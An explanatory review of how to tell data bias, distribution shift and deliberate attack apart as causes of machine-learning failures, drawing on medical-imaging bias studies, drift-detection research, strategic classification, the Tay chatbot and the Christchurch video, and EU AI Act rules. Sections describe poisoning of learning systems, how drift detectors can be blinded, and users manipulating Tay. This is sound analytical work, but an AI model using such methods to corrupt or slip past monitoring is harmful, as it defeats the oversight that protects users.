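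Like Moreno-Torres and colleagues, Castro and colleagues treat biased selection separately from the kinds of shift. If selection depends on both the image and the outcome, it can create a pattern that does not exist in the population. For example, a teaching collection might accept only scans that show an unusual shadow or come from a patient with a confirmed disease. Every scan in it without a shadow then comes from an ill patient, and a model could learn that the absence of a shadow is a sign of disease.

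### Group differences to model and group differences to remove

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, apply the same reasoning to groups of patients within one dataset. They ask what a model with no error on its training data would still get wrong, which separates flaws in the data from flaws in the model. Such a model could still fail if the disease is more common in some groups (a prevalence disparity), if it looks different across groups (a presentation disparity), or if annotators label it by different criteria (an annotation disparity). Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, write these disparities as differences between groups, a, in P(z|a), P(x|z, a) and P(y|z, a), where z is the underlying disease and x stands only for the features that the disease causes.

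Each disparity can be a fact that the model should learn or a bias that someone should remove. *No Fair Lunch* gives a medical example of both for each:

| Disparity | A difference to model | A difference to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common cancer appears in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
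| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis from a CT scan | Software extracts labels from radiology reports and does worse in some languages |

As a rule of thumb, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining a setting without the bias and asking whether the difference would still be there. The link between age and Alzheimer's would remain, so a model that cannot use age would make worse predictions for no benefit. The effect of poor access to a clinic would disappear. The answer often depends on medical and ethical knowledge, and they recommend asking a medical ethicist. The answer also affects how to read a high score on data like the training data. The score is a good sign if the difference is legitimate, but if the difference is a bias, the score may only mean that the model has reproduced it.

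### Two causal stories for one dataset

In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) argue that for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. A trained model that is appropriate under one may be inappropriate under another.

In an invented example, doctors recorded 80% of younger patients with a certain shadow on their scans as ill, but only 40% of older patients with the same shadow. The shadow may often be an old scar in older people, in which case 40% is correct. Or 80% of the older patients may also have been ill, and the doctors missed half of them. Both explanations fit all the records, including those the developer set aside for testing. A classifier that gives older patients with the shadow a 40% risk is right in the first case and underestimates their risk by half in the second. A few labels would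 have helped in the dispute over the 68% of positive tests, but this dispute persists even when every case has a label.

Attributing the failure therefore requires knowledge from outside the dataset. Here, that could come from biopsies or from a second reading by doctors who do not know the patients' ages. Castro and colleagues recommend that developers reconstruct a dataset's history before training: who was eligible, which machines took the images, who labelled them and under what policy.

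The causal view is also weakest here, because somebody has to draw the diagram and may get it wrong. Real data can contain both legitimate and illegitimate differences, and Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could handle both together. General statistics don't help much with a particular case either. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, classed 38% of the bias instances it found as problems of data representation and 19% as label and annotation bias. The review warns that these figures reflect how often researchers report each source, not how much of the performance gap each one causes.

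### The chest X-ray dispute

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied whether models miss disease more often in some patient groups. They used three public collections with 707,626 images in total: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. They trained neural networks on each collection and on all three combined.

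The labels came from software that reads radiologists' written reports. An image counts as "no finding" if the software found none of the listed diseases. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model classes as "no finding". Because models output a score, the researchers had to choose a cut-off. They used a single cut-off for all groups, the one with the best F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases).

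In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more frequent among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. Only the Boston data recorded race and insurance, but women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert. In ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The researchers thought small numbers might partly explain this exception, and they noted that the hospital admits only patients with illnesses under study there.

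Groups with more underdiagnosis had less of the opposite error, in which the model reports disease in a patient recorded as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that random noise would have raised both error rates, and concluded that the models selectively underdiagnose underserved groups. They suspected the disparities come from the data. Doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups, so the labels may contain the same bias, and the models may amplify it.

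Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that population shift, prevalence shift and annotation shift between the groups could each contribute to such gaps. In CheXpert, the "no finding" rate among women over 40 is 7% for white women and 9% for Asian and Black women. Among women under 40, it is 15% for white women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. They expect a single cut-off to produce unequal errors when rates differ this much.

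To see why, suppose that 8% of older patients and 18% of younger ones are healthy, that every label is correct, and that disease looks the same at every age. A model that can infer age from the image will combine the appearance of the scan with the rate for that age group (the figures are invented):

| Scan | Share of ill patients | Share of healthy patients | Probability of "no finding", older | Probability of "no finding", younger |
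|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Faint marks | 20% | 50% | 18% | 35% |
| Strong marks | 75% | 10% | 1% | 3% |

With a cut-off of 30%, the model classes only clear scans as healthy in older patients, but both clear and faint scans as healthy in younger patients. It misses 5% of the ill older patients and 25% of the ill younger ones, and it wrongly classes 60% of the healthy older patients and 10% of the healthy younger ones as ill. Prevalence alone therefore produces the inverse pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as evidence of selective underdiagnosis.

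Biased labels could have the same effect. If doctors overlook disease in young Black women, more of their reports will end in "no finding", and the model will learn a high rate of healthy scans, just as it would if these women really were healthier. The 21% in CheXpert fits both explanations.

Any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels, because the researchers split each collection at random. Suppose doctors overlooked disease in 20 of 100 ill patients. A model that repeats all 20 mistakes gets a perfect score on those patients, while a model that finds the disease appears to have made 20 errors. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the measured gaps are reliable evidence of underdiagnosis only if the test labels are largely correct. But then the training labels are largely correct too, and the models cannot have learned the bias from them.

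Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) published a second objection, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*, where Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques. Their original paper had already acknowledged that the labels are not an unbiased ground truth and that disease rates differ between groups. But it defined bias as a difference in performance, whatever the cause, and argued that a group whose illnesses the model misses more often is at a disadvantage, even if this is because the disease is rarer in that group.

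The paper also rejected separate cut-offs for each group as a general solution, because cut-offs for small groups are unreliable, the number of cut-offs multiplies with every added attribute, and self-reported race is not a consistent category. It acknowledged that separate cut-offs could easily equalise underdiagnosis alone, though this might create large gaps in the opposite error.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The cause of an error makes no difference to a patient whom a triage system wrongly sends home, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues have good grounds for calling the gap a danger. Their explanation of the gap is less secure, because the objection from Bernhardt and colleagues shows that the 2021 design cannot identify the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models are fair, and they did not measure how much each shift contributed.

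### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would be independent diagnoses for a sample from every group. Suppose 200 young Black women and 200 young white women, all with "no finding" in their reports, have CT scans. If the scans reveal overlooked disease in 30 of the Black women and 10 of the white women, the original labels are biased. If they reveal it in about 10 of each, the labels are probably not the reason for the gap, and differences in disease rates and patient mix are more likely explanations. Rebalancing the training data can't replace this check, because it could narrow the gap measured with the original labels whether or not those labels are correct.

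The existing labels are not reliable enough for this purpose. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper that shares four authors with the 2021 study, calls them "silver" labels at best. Bernhardt and colleagues cite an F1 score of 0.76 for the software's "no finding" label when checked against radiologists' annotations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The choice of reference labels also matters a great deal. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares five sources of labels for a collection of about 650 cases. Depending on the source, the share with "no finding" ranges from 2.5% to 19.8%, and the share with an enlarged heart from 2.6% to 23.5%. Anyone who relabels the X-rays would have to settle on a diagnostic standard before looking at the groups.

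Jones and Glocker took a different approach and created underdiagnosis on purpose. In eleven combinations of medical dataset and patient attribute, they relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They trained models on these labels and on the originals, and tested both on the original labels. The damage depended on how easily a model could tell the groups apart from the images, which they call *subgroup separability*:

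P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, a) P(a|x)

An image pattern might mean illness in 80% of cases in two equally large groups, while false labels lower the recorded rate to 60% in one of them. A model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts 70% for everyone with the pattern, because the correct labels in one group partly offset the false labels in the other. A model that can tell them apart predicts 80% for the correctly labeled group and 60% for the underdiagnosed group, so the whole error falls on the underdiagnosed group.

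Jones and Glocker measured separability by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC chest X-rays. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy when it was below 0.9. All the chest X-ray combinations were above 0.9, and MIT reports that such models become very good at predicting race, sex and age without being trained to. If doctors' underdiagnosis biased the X-ray labels, the models were therefore probably able to learn that bias. The experiment does not establish that the labels contained this bias, and its "original" X-ray labels came from the same kind of software.

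*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* applies the same measure to a newer model, trained on images and text, and finds that underdiagnosis rates differ by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Disease rates probably differ between those ages too, so the objection about prevalence applies again.

### When cost stands in for need

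In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had a measure of health separate from the label. They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicts a patient's health-care costs from insurance claims and does not use race as an input. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme.

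The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (4.8 compared with 3.8). When the researchers simulated a selection in which the two groups had to be equally ill at the cut-off, the share of Black patients among the automatic candidates rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

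The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. Jones and colleagues would call this an annotation disparity, because the same need, z, led to a different label, y, depending on the group.

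A more representative sample would not have fixed this. Suppose that equally ill patients cost $8,000 a year if they are white and $6,200 if they are Black. With more Black patients in the training data, the algorithm would estimate the $6,200 more precisely and still rank Black patients as less needy. Changing the label from cost to the number of active chronic conditions did help. When the researchers trained a model to predict each label, using the same patients and inputs, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with the cost model and 26.7% with the chronic-conditions model.

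The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Press reports identified the developer as Optum, which said publicly that the tool predicts cost, as designed, and should not replace a doctor's knowledge of a patient's needs. This supports another diagnosis, that a sound cost predictor failed because hospitals used it to measure need. The right diagnosis depends on what Optum sold the tool for. If it was sold to forecast budgets, cost was the right label and the hospitals used the tool outside its intended purpose, but if it was sold to choose patients for extra care, cost was the wrong label from the beginning.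 Optum's remark about doctors suggests it expected the tool to inform decisions about care, which makes it harder to argue that the hospitals misused it.

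## The security view: what matters is whether someone adapted to the system

The clinic's clientele would have aged whichever classifier the clinic had bought. But the broker, if he did exploit the product, would have sent younger people had the product missed illness in them. On the security view, this difference matters most. In the causal diagrams of Castro and colleagues, the setting affects the data, but no arrow runs from the finished model back to the data. A diagram that included an opponent would need that arrow, because the opponent chooses what data to submit based on how the model behaves.

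Whether someone adapted to the system affects what a repair can achieve. Retraining a model doesn't change how a population ages, but an opponent who loses one weakness looks for another, so a low error rate on last month's attacks is poor evidence about next month's. If the system learns from the cases it receives, retraining may even make it behave as the opponent wants.

### Three marks of adversarial drift

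Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call this kind of change *adversarial drift*. They give three marks that distinguish it from ordinary concept drift:

- Only the malicious class changes.
- The change depends on the deployed classifier, because the adversary studies the classifier before trying to evade it.
- The change aims to defeat that classifier, and it matters only if performance drops.

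The adversary in this view needs no inside knowledge. He submits test cases like any other customer, notes which ones the system accepts, and produces variations on those. Since he is reacting to a particular model, its designer has some control over which drifts can occur.

Spam and card fraud are standard examples, but neither fits the marks perfectly. When a spammer rewords his messages, the personal emails in the same inboxes don't change, so an analyst with labelled mail can check that only the spam has changed. But honest senders react to filters too, as when a shop rewords a newsletter that keeps landing in the spam folder. And a change that affects only the malicious class may have nothing to do with the classifier. When banks introduced chip cards, fraudsters moved from counterfeit cards in shops to online purchases because of the chip, regardless of which fraud model a bank used.

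Dependence on the model is harder to observe but more informative. Suppose one bank's model examines payments from $500 upwards and another's from $1,000 upwards. If fraudulent payments cluster just below each bank's limit, a general trend in crime probably doesn't explain it. A single bank could move its limit and see whether the fraud follows. This evidence is less clear when attacks spread. A spammer may tune messages to get past one popular filter and then send them to everybody, so the operators of other filters see a drift that depends on somebody else's model.

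The last mark combines a purpose with an effect, and either can occur without the other. A spammer who switches from watches to cryptocurrency because the market has changed may get past a filter without trying to. A fraudster whose attempts all fail has the purpose but causes no drop in performance, though a bank's security team would still want to know about him. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of an adversary, and evidence that someone changed their behaviour in response to the model is much stronger.

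### Telling poisoned data from a real change

Some systems keep learning while in use. They often rely on a *drift detector*, a program that monitors the incoming data or the model's errors. When these change enough, the detector triggers the replacement of the old model with one trained on recent cases. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that an attacker can exploit this with false data. While the real data is stable, false data can make the system adapt to a change that never happened. During a real change, it can slow or cancel the adaptation. False data can also use up the budget for labelling new cases, even if the experts recognise every fake.

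Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of poisoning. In *instance-based* poisoning, the attacker inserts individual corrupted cases, such as ones with false labels. In *concept-based* poisoning, the attacker crafts a group of similar cases so that they look like a genuine new pattern instead of scattered outliers. Concept-based poisoning takes considerable knowledge of the real data.

Their own detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to compress and reconstruct recent cases. It reconstructs familiar cases well, so a change in the trend of its reconstruction error suggests drift. To protect the detector from poisoning, they added a training rule that limits the influence of extreme cases and a noise model that switches off inputs that look corrupted.

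Korycki and Krawczyk tested their detector on twelve data streams, six artificial and six real, with between 1 million and 9.6 million cases each. They simulated the attacks because no benchmark of streams poisoned by real attackers existed. For instance-based poisoning, they gave false labels to a random 5% to 25% of the cases. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 cases. They ran the same type of classifier with their detector and with five established ones.

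With the established detectors, accuracy often approached guessing as the share of false labels rose, and under heavy concept-based poisoning it fell below guessing. With the new detector, accuracy never dropped sharply under instance-based poisoning, even with 25% false labels. The paper also gives a robustness score for each detector. Averaged over the twelve streams, the new detector scored 0.82 under instance-based poisoning and 0.75 under concept-based poisoning, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best established one. (The paper's formula defines the score as a *loss* of performance, which would make high scores bad. But its rankings treat high scores as good, and the accuracy results agree with the rankings, so the scores presumably measure the performance that remains.)

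The detector distinguishes poisoning from valid drift by their patterns in the data stream. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that a real change becomes more and more present as the stream goes on, whereas attacks come periodically and make up a small part of the data. An attacker who slowly increased the amount of poisoned data could therefore look like a real change, and a real change that lasted two days could look like an attack. Deliberately flipped labels can also look the same as careless errors, so the experiment with false labels tests resistance to bad data in general, even though Korycki and Krawczyk insist that malice makes poisoning different from noise.

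### Drift that detectors miss

An attacker may also want a real change to go unnoticed. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out which changes a detector will miss however much data it receives. Most detectors compare the data in two windows of time, so they miss a change that leaves the average mix of data the same in both.

Suppose each window holds 100 cases, and the stream alternates between 50 cases of one type and 50 of another. Any 100 consecutive cases contain 50 of each type, so two neighbouring windows always match, although the data change completely every 50 cases. More generally, let f(t) be the share of the first type at time t. If the detector compares neighbouring windows of length l, it misses the drift exactly when

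f(t) = f(t + l) for all t

Hinder and colleagues built such streams and ran each combination of stream and detector 500 times. For a repeating pattern, they recorded the smallest p-value that the detector found anywhere in the stream. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. When the detector compared two neighbouring windows of 100 cases, the smallest p-value was mostly between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to raise an alarm. A detector that compared new cases with a growing record of the past found the same drift, with p-values of practically zero. Running two detectors with different windows therefore helps, because one may detect a drift that the other misses.

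Drift can escape detection without an attacker. Hinder and colleagues used this blind spot deliberately when they monitored pressure in a water network, where demand follows a weekly cycle. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but with one-week windows it ignored the cycle and mainly flagged a leak. A drift that escaped detection is therefore little evidence that anybody designed it to.

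### What the definitions require

The terminology that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that predict or classify, it distinguishes three goals:

| Goal | Definition, in short | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Deliberate interference that denies others timely and reliable access | Poisoning, or queries that consume time and energy |
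| Integrity violation | Deliberate interference that makes the system err in the adversary's favour | Evasion during use, or poisoning during training |
| Privacy compromise | Leakage of restricted information about the model or its training data | Queries to the finished model |

For generative systems such as chatbots, the report adds misuse as another goal. *Evasion* is its term for attacks with adversarial inputs. An attack is *white-box* if the attacker knows everything about the system and *black-box* if the attacker knows little or nothing about it.

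The word "deliberate" makes intent part of the definition of the first two goals in the table. But the report classifies attacks and does not specify what evidence would show that one took place. Its list of capabilities can still help an investigator, because every attack requires at least one of them: control of the training data, its labels, the model, the source code or the inputs during use, or just permission to send queries. If access records show that no outsider could have altered the company's copy of the training data, no outsider poisoned it directly, although the company may have collected data that somebody had already corrupted.

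Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a reporting form for AI security incidents, based on interviews with twelve industry experts. They define an incident as an event that actually or potentially affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. The definition doesn't mention an attacker. It also relies on a standard that equates integrity with accuracy and completeness, so the ageing of the clinic's clientele might count as an incident if a missed illness harmed someone.

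The form is stricter. One question is whether there is evidence that a person or entity purposely caused the incident by targeting the system's security. The sample "yes" answer describes an attacker who altered a case until it passed a check, and the sample "no" answer describes a user who got a wrong result because they didn't know that the training data left out a certain disease. Bieringer and colleagues explain that the question is there to make sure an incident meets their definition, but the definition has no such requirement, perhaps because they assumed there would be an attacker. The form also has questions about who had access to the data and the model, and whether the actual use differed from the intended one, but it sets no standard for how strong the evidence of intent has to be.

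### People who adapt without attacking

A loan applicant who learns how a lender scores people will try to score better. He has adapted to the model, but few people would call him an attacker. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) study this situation in *Strategic Classification*. A decision-maker publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), measured as a fraction of what acceptance is worth, and chooses the x′ that maximises

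f(x′) − c(x, x′)

*Strategic classification* is the problem of finding a classifier that is still accurate after people have responded to it in this way.

Suppose a lender accepts everyone who scores at least 60. Acceptance is worth $310 to an applicant and each extra point costs $30, so applicants will pay for up to ten points. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 score 60 or more, and 10% of them would default. Another 200 score between 50 and 59, and 30% of them would default. Before the cut-off becomes public, the lender accepts only the first group, and 50 of those 500 people default.

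Afterwards, the 200 applicants just below the cut-off raise their scores to reach it. If they do so by cosmetic means, such as moving debts between accounts, they are no more likely to repay than before. The lender then has 700 borrowers and 50 + 60 = 110 defaults, or 15.7%. If they reach the same scores by paying off debts and become as reliable as the other 500 borrowers, there are 70 defaults, which is still 10%.

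The lender could raise the cut-off to 70. People who score between 50 and 59 would then need at least eleven points, which cost more than the loan is worth to them, so the lender would again lend only to the original 500 borrowers. But those who score between 60 and 69 would have to pay for points to get a loan they already deserved.

*Performative prediction* is a broader idea from a 2020 paper of that name by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is about. D(θ) is the distribution of the data when a model with parameters θ is in use, so the error that matters is the average error on D(θ), not on the data from before the release. In the example, the public cut-off of 60 raises the number of people who score at least 60 from 500 to 700. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the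 same model. A prediction can be performative even if nobody acts strategically, as when a navigation app fills an empty road by sending drivers down it.

Strategic applicants respond to the model, but that is not enough to make them attackers. Their scores changed because of the lender's cut-off, much as fraud may adapt to a bank's limit. But 140 of the 200 people who bought points would have repaid, and the buyers wanted a loan whether or not the model judged them correctly. To call someone an attacker, the lender would also need evidence of deception or a broken rule. Forging a payslip clearly qualifies and paying a debt early does not. Moving debts between accounts for a week is a less clear case, and the answer may depend on what the lender's terms allow.

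### Tay: an attack on a system that learned from strangers

In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that imitated a young American woman. Within hours it was repeating other people's racist and political remarks and then producing its own. According to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account.

Microsoft blamed some users from the beginning. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described a coordinated effort to abuse the bot's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made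 a "critical oversight" about this one, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

Critics blamed Tay's design. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* quotes Tay's website as promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". A bot that learns from any stranger will also learn from hostile ones. Madhumita Murgia of the *Telegraph* expected Microsoft to call the affair a well-meaning experiment and turn the debate to the hatefulness of Twitter users, but she thought the artificial intelligence itself was the bigger problem.

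Microsoft's account is plausible, but the company published little evidence for it. PCWorld noted that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had asked Tay to repeat phrases, which it then also learned. Users gave Tay adversarial inputs if it only echoed what they asked it to say, but they poisoned it if it later used those phrases in conversations with other people. The message logs could show which happened, and whether the hostile accounts had planned their messages together or many individuals had found the same joke on their own.

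Even good evidence that the users coordinated would not refute the critics. Tay failed because hostile users exploited it and because Microsoft had let it learn from them, and Lee admitted something close to both in his apology.

### The Christchurch video: one incident with two diagnoses

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Five days later Guy Rosen, a vice-president at Facebook, published *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. He gave different reasons for why the company's systems had not stopped the live broadcast and why they had not stopped the copies that followed.

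The live broadcast did not trigger Facebook's automatic detection. Rosen wrote that such systems need many thousands of examples, which Facebook had for nudity and terrorist propaganda but not for this kind of event, because such events are rare. A more sensitive system might have flagged thousands of harmless video game streams and kept reviewers from noticing real violence. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and none reported it while it was running. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended.

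Once Facebook had the video, it could compare uploads with it to find copies, so a shortage of examples no longer explained the misses. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, but about 300,000, roughly one in five, got through. Rosen attributed this partly to a group of "bad actors" who worked together and kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct variants.

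The gunman was clearly hostile and misused the live-streaming service, but Rosen's account contains no sign that he adapted his broadcast to Facebook's classifier. The classifier missed the broadcast because its developers had too few examples of such footage, which is a gap in the training data. The re-uploads were at least partly an attack on the matching system. A single label for the whole incident would therefore be wrong about either the live stage or the re-uploads.

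The remedies differed too. Later in 2019, Facebook arranged to get footage from police firearms training to give its classifier more examples. More examples would do little against people who edit a known video. To catch screen recordings, the company turned to matching the soundtrack.

### When attackers and innocent users send the same input

Rosen also wrote that many people had made the video harder to match without meaning to. Some had filmed a screen with a phone and sent the recording to a friend, and websites had re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Filming a screen changes the angle, colours and edges of the picture, and a deliberate edit might do the same. A single altered copy therefore can't show whether the person who uploaded it was trying to evade detection.

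The main limit of the security view is that it classifies failures by intent, but the system receives only inputs, and the same input can come from an attacker or an innocent user. Even behaviour that is much more common among attackers may be weak evidence of an attack, because most users are innocent.

Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 accounts belong to fraudsters. In a given week, 80% of the fraudsters and 2% of the honest customers make several failed payments in a row, each a little smaller than the last. An honest customer might do this because she isn't sure how much is left in her account. The pattern turns up in 80 fraudulent accounts and 1,998 honest ones, so only about 4% of the accounts that show it belong to fraudsters.

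Now suppose the bank's logs also show which accounts share a device with twenty others. If half of the fraudsters and one in a thousand honest customers do, and device sharing is unrelated to the payment pattern within each group, about 40 fraudulent accounts and 2 honest ones show both signs. The proportion of fraudsters among the accounts identified rises to about 95%, and the additional evidence comes entirely from the logs.

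Other conduct can be equally strong evidence, such as the trial cases and messages that could expose the clinic's broker, or a new evasion soon after each repair. None of this is conclusive by itself, because security researchers also send trial cases, and strategic loan applicants also respond when a lender moves its cut-off.

The company that operates the system usually holds these logs, and it may prefer being seen as the victim of an attack to being seen as the maker of a bad product. Microsoft and Facebook both told the public about coordinated hostile users, and outsiders had to rely largely on each company's word. If the company has kept the logs, an outside investigator with access to them could check such a claim.

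## The intended-use view: what matters is whether the system was used as specified

The company's lawyer can make her case with only the product documentation and the patients' ages, without knowing what the broker intended. Regulators, product-safety engineers and courts often begin the same way, by comparing how people used a system with what its developer specified. If the two differ, they ask whether the developer should have expected that use.

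If the clinic product misses an illness in a patient of 50, the company is responsible whatever the technical cause, because the specification covers patients of that age. It doesn't cover a patient of 74, but the company may still be responsible for missing an illness in one, because this use was foreseeable. The intended-use test is more useful for assigning duties than for explaining errors, because what the documentation specifies doesn't change how likely the classifier is to be wrong about the older patient.

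### Purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, calls a developer that markets a system under its own name the *provider*. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation, and the promotional or sales materials and statements. A contradictory sales brochure would therefore weaken the lawyer's case under the act too.

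The act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It therefore covers cases where no user makes a mistake, for example if the clinic's booking software automatically sends every patient's record to the classifier.

Most of the relevant duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the step that requires the provider to adopt measures refers only to the risks of intended use, so the duty to prevent foreseeable misuse is less clear than the duty to evaluate it.

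### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing what a system is for. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if someone changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. It also happens if they put their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modify one.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which a company's employee screens CVs with Microsoft's assistant Copilot, although Microsoft's usage policy forbids customers to filter job applications with it. The company might then become the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry quoted in the article, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might not notice that they had become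 providers.

The clinic's case is less clear. If the classifier was high-risk from the start, the rule about a changed purpose doesn't apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The clinic would then become the provider only through a *substantial modification*, which Article 3 defines as a change to the system that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or modifies its assessed purpose. It is debatable whether using the same software on different patients counts as a change to the system.

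When someone else becomes the provider, the original provider has to cooperate with them. Since July 2026, this duty has explicitly included sharing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. However, the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. In the Copilot example, the company could therefore have all the duties of a provider without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

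### Data and robustness, judged against the purpose

The AI Act also ties its standards for training data to the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data for a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used.

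The same dataset can therefore be adequate for one product and inadequate for another. If the company sells its classifier only for adults under sixty, it has no obvious need for records of older patients. If it sells the classifier for all adults, a dataset with 80% younger patients is probably not representative enough for a clinic where 70% of patients are older. The clinic's manager can call the data flawed only for a particular purpose, and the lawyer's documents help establish what that purpose was.

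Article 10 also covers label bias, at least in part, because providers have to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer that uses health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need would have to write this assumption down, so a reviewer could object before any hospital used the product.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page treats ordinary change and attack separately. One paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The next requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and it names data poisoning and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects non-adversarial robustness with distribution shift, and gives a new X-ray machine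 as an example of a change a system might encounter in use.

Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Deployers can compare their own results with it, though a single overall figure is of limited use. The clinic could not tell from an advertised accuracy of 91% that the product is correct for only 75% of older patients.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The definitions in Article 3 have applied since 2 February 2025.

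### Product liability: foreseeable use, dates and updates

The AI Act sets out what companies must do, whereas product liability law determines who compensates an injured person. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

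A court assessing this has to consider reasonably foreseeable use. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), referred to foreseeable "use and misuse", but the final article has only "use". The European Union (2024) explains in the directive's introductory recitals that foreseeable use still includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration or children behaving predictably. Under the same recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A line in the manual about patients over sixty would therefore help the company less than an entry screen that rejected them.

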